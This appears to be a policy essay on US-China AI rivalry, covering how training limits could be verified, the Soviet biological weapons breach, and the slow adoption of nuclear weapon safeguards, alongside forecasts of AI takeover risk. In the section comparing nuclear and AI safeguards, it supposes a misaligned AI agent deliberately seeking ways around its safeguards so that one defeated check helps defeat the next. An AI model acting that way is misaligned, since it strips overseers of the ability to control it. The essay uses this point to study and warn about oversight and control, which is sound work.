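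Satellites can find large data centres by their size, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors would have to go inside, or read records that the chips produced, to learn whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Either method might expose commercial and military secrets.

A limit on training runs would probably specify an amount of computation. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 achieves in training. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days, which would give inspectors most of a year to find it. But if better methods cut the computation needed for the same model to an eighth, 10,000 chips could train it in 36 days without breaking the limit. Negotiators would therefore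 have to keep lowering the limit and bring ever smaller and more ordinary data centres under inspection.

Deployment is the hardest thing to verify. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive, and copying it costs almost nothing. Better tools can also make a model more capable after inspectors have tested it. An army could show visitors a drone that waits for an officer's approval, then remove that requirement with a software update. The statement Bessent described concerns deployment, so neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping to it.

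MIRI concludes that the line should come much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. This would be easier to monitor and leave more time to respond, but it would also restrict harmless uses of AI. The American defence think tank NIPP rejects this approach because it considers AI a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons that states can count and cap. NIPP also argues that China would gain by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in models and chips. The first objection is strong against limits on models but weaker against limits on chips, since NIPP itself describes the rivalry as a competition over industrial inputs. The second objection is a reason to insist on verification, because a state that expects its rival to cheat will not accept limits without it.

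### The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how badly an agreement can fail when forbidden work looks like permitted work. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsoring governments, expanded its biological weapons programme anyway. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

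In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

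A secret AI programme would differ in some ways, since it would need large numbers of chips from a few factories. But the Soviet programme was also large, and outsiders still could not establish its purpose, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Data centres are at least as ambiguous. The cover-up at Sverdlovsk also suggests that a government might not use the incident channel if it lost control of something it had promised not to build, because it could not report the accident without admitting the breach. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that a prompt warning would not by itself bring sanctions.

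The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because officials saw little military use for the weapons. It didn't need inspectors to make it keep a promise it had so little reason to break. An unverified agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches might hold for the same reason, because few leaders want to give that decision away. A ban on secret frontier AI training would be much more tempting to break, since a state that cheated would gain most when everyone else complied. The ban would need inspections from the start, and both governments would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that also serve their armed forces.

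## Effects that could last for decades

Many consequences of the contracts, court cases and summits of 2025 and 2026 will not last long enough to affect the risk of losing control in the 2030s and 2040s. Supply contracts expire, a new defence secretary could withdraw the order that put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and a jump in chip prices fades as factories increase production. One way to judge whether an effect would persist is to ask what would happen if its cause disappeared. The Pentagon could stop buying from xAI with little effect beyond some lost revenue for the company, but if it stopped using Maven, its staff would have to rebuild older tools and relearn how to use them.

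### What keeps an effect in place

Legal precedents last because courts generally follow earlier decisions. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" binds later panels of that court unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it, or Congress rewrites the law. Judge Lin's August 2026 ruling for Anthropic does not bind other judges, because it came from a trial court. A precedent can also have an effect without further lawsuits if suppliers stop asking for the kind of contract terms that got Anthropic excluded.

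Doctrine is what a military teaches its officers about how to fight. It lasts because the military writes its manuals, buys its equipment and promotes its people to fit it. An officer trained to let machines pick most targets would have to argue against that system to bring back slower, human approval of targets. A defeat, a serious accident or a statute can change doctrine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The article adds that governments can change or ignore laws.

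An army stays dependent on an AI system because the people who could do the work without it leave and nobody replaces them. Exercises with the AI switched off can reverse the dependence fairly easily while experienced staff are still serving. After they retire, the army has to train a new generation with few people left to teach it.

Safety staff learn from what happens to their colleagues. If a tester delays a system and then misses a promotion, others will report fewer problems, and new recruits will assume this is normal. Managers can change this by letting testers take problems directly to someone senior who does not depend on the system's success.

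Mistrust between states lasts because each side plans for the worst, and secrecy prevents either from proving that it has changed. Years of kept promises can reduce mistrust, but one discovered violation may bring it back. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but both see lasting mistrust as a danger. They think the United States should stop antagonising China now if making superintelligence go well will need a global treaty.

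### Why timing matters

A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 26 percent over 30 years. A rule that halves the yearly risk cuts the total to 14 percent (1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14), and it still does most of its good if it arrives a few years late. But suppose that all the danger falls in a two-year transition, at 14 percent a year. The total is again 26 percent, but a late rule is worth much less:

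| When the rule takes effect | Steady risk over 30 years | Two-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the danger | 14% | 14% |
| One year late | 14% | 20% |
| Two years late | 15% | 26% |
| Ten years late | 18% | 26% |

These figures are only illustrations, but some forecasters expect a short transition, and Gan's model of the race assumes one of 18 months. If the transition is short, the rules already in force when it begins matter most, along with some temporary effects. For example, a defence secretary who serves for three years hardly changes a 30-year total, but could be in office for the whole of a two-year transition.

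### When forecasters expect the danger

In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which even the US president would be as powerless to stop the AI systems as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

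A week later, he gave an interview as a private citizen, published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

The interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has a slightly longer timetable. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, mostly because of AI. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research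 and development by August, up from under 1 percent in February. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he concedes that current models are less productive at work because they still lack basic learning abilities.

Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

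Christiano's 10 percent is a chance of catastrophe, while Patel and Erdil mostly forecast what AI will be able to do. If Erdil's median is right, legislatures have more than a decade to write laws and armies have time to revise their doctrine, but if Christiano or Patel is right, most of the rules that will matter are already in force or under negotiation. Even on Erdil's forecast, a government that prepared only for 2040 would be taking up to a one-in-five chance that the most dangerous period arrived before it was ready.

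Better security at the laboratories would help on any of these timetables, but Christiano thinks it would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, though he admits that few people share this view.

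### How safeguards reached nuclear weapons

The history of US nuclear weapons since 1945 shows how long safeguards can lag behind a weapon during a rivalry. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. The armed forces, which expected to fight the Soviet Union at short notice, tended to care more about ensuring that weapons would work when authorised than about preventing accidental or unauthorised detonations.

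An early safeguard for US nuclear bombs was to store their cores separately, in vaults that only a few employees of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission could unlock. The technology blog computer.rip (2023) explains that this clashed with deterrence because assembling the bombs was slow, and once the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles, the United States might have had to respond before its crews could finish. Designers turned to weapons with the core sealed inside, and the armed forces took custody of them, so rivalry with the Soviet Union removed a safeguard that had worked.

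Coded locks, known as permissive action links, came next. A researcher at RAND had the idea in 1957 or 1958, and a weapons laboratory showed officers a prototype in 1960. According to Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link*, the officers considered it redundant because they thought their existing controls were adequate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

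This resistance gave way mainly because of fears about allies. American weapons were spreading to bases in Europe, where an allied government might seize one or a disturbed individual might try to fire one. The National Security Archive records that President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962, Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, resisted locks on its bombs for almost two decades.

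Protection against accidents took longer. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single switch may have been all that kept one of its bombs from exploding at full power. After another crash, in Greenland in January 1968, the Pentagon required new weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, describes how engineers met this requirement. They isolated the parts that fire the weapon behind two switches, called strong links. One lets power through only after an operator enters a code, and the other only after the weapon senses motion that matches its proper flight path. If each fails in at most one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail in at most one accident in a million. Engineers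 also added a "weak link" that breaks early in a fire, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

| Safeguard | Available | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Locks on weapons in Europe | Prototype in 1960 | Ordered in 1962 |
| Accident protection in new weapons | Designed in 1972 | First used in 1977 |
| Accident protection in the whole stockpile | Designed in 1972 | In 52 percent of weapons around 1990 |

The locks went ahead quickly because Kennedy made further deployment depend on them. The accident protection had to go into thousands of weapons that the armed forces already held and considered safe. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that had designed the protection, asked the government to refit or retire the older weapons. The government commissioned studies, and in its programme to refit the stockpile it gave priority to building new weapons. The air force removed one of the missile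 types that worried the engineers most from its alert bombers only in 1990, after the problem became public.

### Why the delay lasted

Drell's panel blamed complacency and the structure of the review process. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups that reviewed its safety, and most of their members usually answered to that service. The Energy Department's top post for nuclear weapons was vacant or had only an acting head for more than three years. An earlier review had warned that "attention to safety has waned". The panel proposed independent teams that could challenge each design and take disputes directly to the two cabinet secretaries. It also wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe.

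The officers who resisted had some good reasons. In the 1960s a safety mechanism in the navy's W47 missile warhead was so unreliable that nobody could trust the warheads to explode, and the navy had to replace them all. Safety could also reduce a weapon's performance. An explosive that is much less likely to go off in a fire has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the more dangerous kind, which makes a warhead heavier. The designers of the W88 warhead for the Trident II missile chose the more dangerous explosive in 1983. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that when critics raised this in 1990, Defence Secretary Dick Cheney called the W88 safe "when properly and safely deployed".

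Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist, wrote in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the nuclear safety record had been perfect for 45 years. No American weapon had exploded with a nuclear yield by accident. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if the risk had been 2 percent a year, there would have been about a 40 percent chance of getting through 45 years without such an explosion (0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.40).

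The end of the Cold War made the remaining problems easier to solve. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* found that most of the panel's concerns had disappeared within a few years, partly because the United States had retired many old weapons.

The superpowers shared some of what they learned. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats contact with the Soviet Union about the locks as a precedent for helping a competitor be safer in order to be safer oneself. Sharing has limits, however. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had decided not to give Pakistan its locks, and that Pakistani officials feared American technology might contain a secret off switch.

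### Where the comparison fails

The one-in-a-million calculation works for a warhead in a fire because the two strong links fail independently. A misaligned AI agent might deliberately look for a way around its safeguards, and a method that defeated one could help it defeat the next, so the failures would no longer be independent. Multiplying two small probabilities could then badly understate the risk.

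A warhead also doesn't change after it is built, so the 1968 standard still applied to a bomb 20 years later. A test of an AI model may be out of date within months, and a model can help build its own successor. If AI safeguards lagged as far behind the technology as nuclear safeguards did, they would arrive long after the transition that Christiano and Patel expect.

Sharing safety methods is also riskier with AI than with nuclear weapons. Giving a rival a better lock for its bombs does not make them more powerful, but giving it a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes the model more useful to its army.

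AI is easier to fix than warheads in one respect, because warheads must be taken apart and refitted one at a time. A developer with a working safeguard can install it in every copy of a model within days, if the customer accepts the update. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, so a military model would probably get the fix later than the commercial one.

### Three courses for the coming decades

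Continued rivalry is likely if the gap between the United States and China stays narrow, neither can check what the other is doing, and laboratories remain easy to steal from. According to Christiano, intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their work on algorithms. A laboratory gains little from pausing to test a model if a rival can steal it and carry on. Under this pressure, developers would tend to keep the safety tests that finish before a release date and cut open-ended research, while each army would hand more decisions to AI to keep pace with the other. Early signs would include shorter testing periods for more capable models, wartime waivers of human approval that stay in force afterwards, and a Chinese state project that gathers the country's scattered computing power in one place.

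One side could also pull far ahead, most likely the United States. Patel's *Dylan Patel* (2026), a podcast interview with the chip industry analyst, discusses a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028, because they earn more from it than anyone else and can outbid their rivals. The lead would widen further if export controls held or AI took over most AI research. The leader could then take longer to test its systems and approve military decisions. But the weaker side might compensate by delegating more to machines, or try to steal or sabotage what it could not match. The first sign of this outcome would be a lag that grew from months to more than a year on several measures. The leader's testing periods would show whether its lead was making anyone safer, because if they did not lengthen as the lag grew, the leader would be using its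 advantage for something else.

Managed restraint would require both governments to fear losing control of AI more than falling slightly behind, and to have some way of checking on each other. Rivalry does not have to undermine safety in every field. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points to China's remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. American regulators and Boeing helped improve Chinese aviation after a series of crashes in the 1990s. Military AI differs from aviation because an army might gain from a rival's AI failures, while neither country gains from the other's plane crashes.

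If both sides accepted the same testing periods, neither would fall behind by being careful, and their armies could keep slower approval procedures. The agreements between Trump and Xi provide a channel for warnings but set no limits on development. More summits and joint statements would be weak signs of restraint, because they require little of either government. It would be a stronger sign if one government used the channel to report an embarrassing incident of its own, let foreign inspectors into a data centre, or held back a finished model because the other had agreed to do the same.
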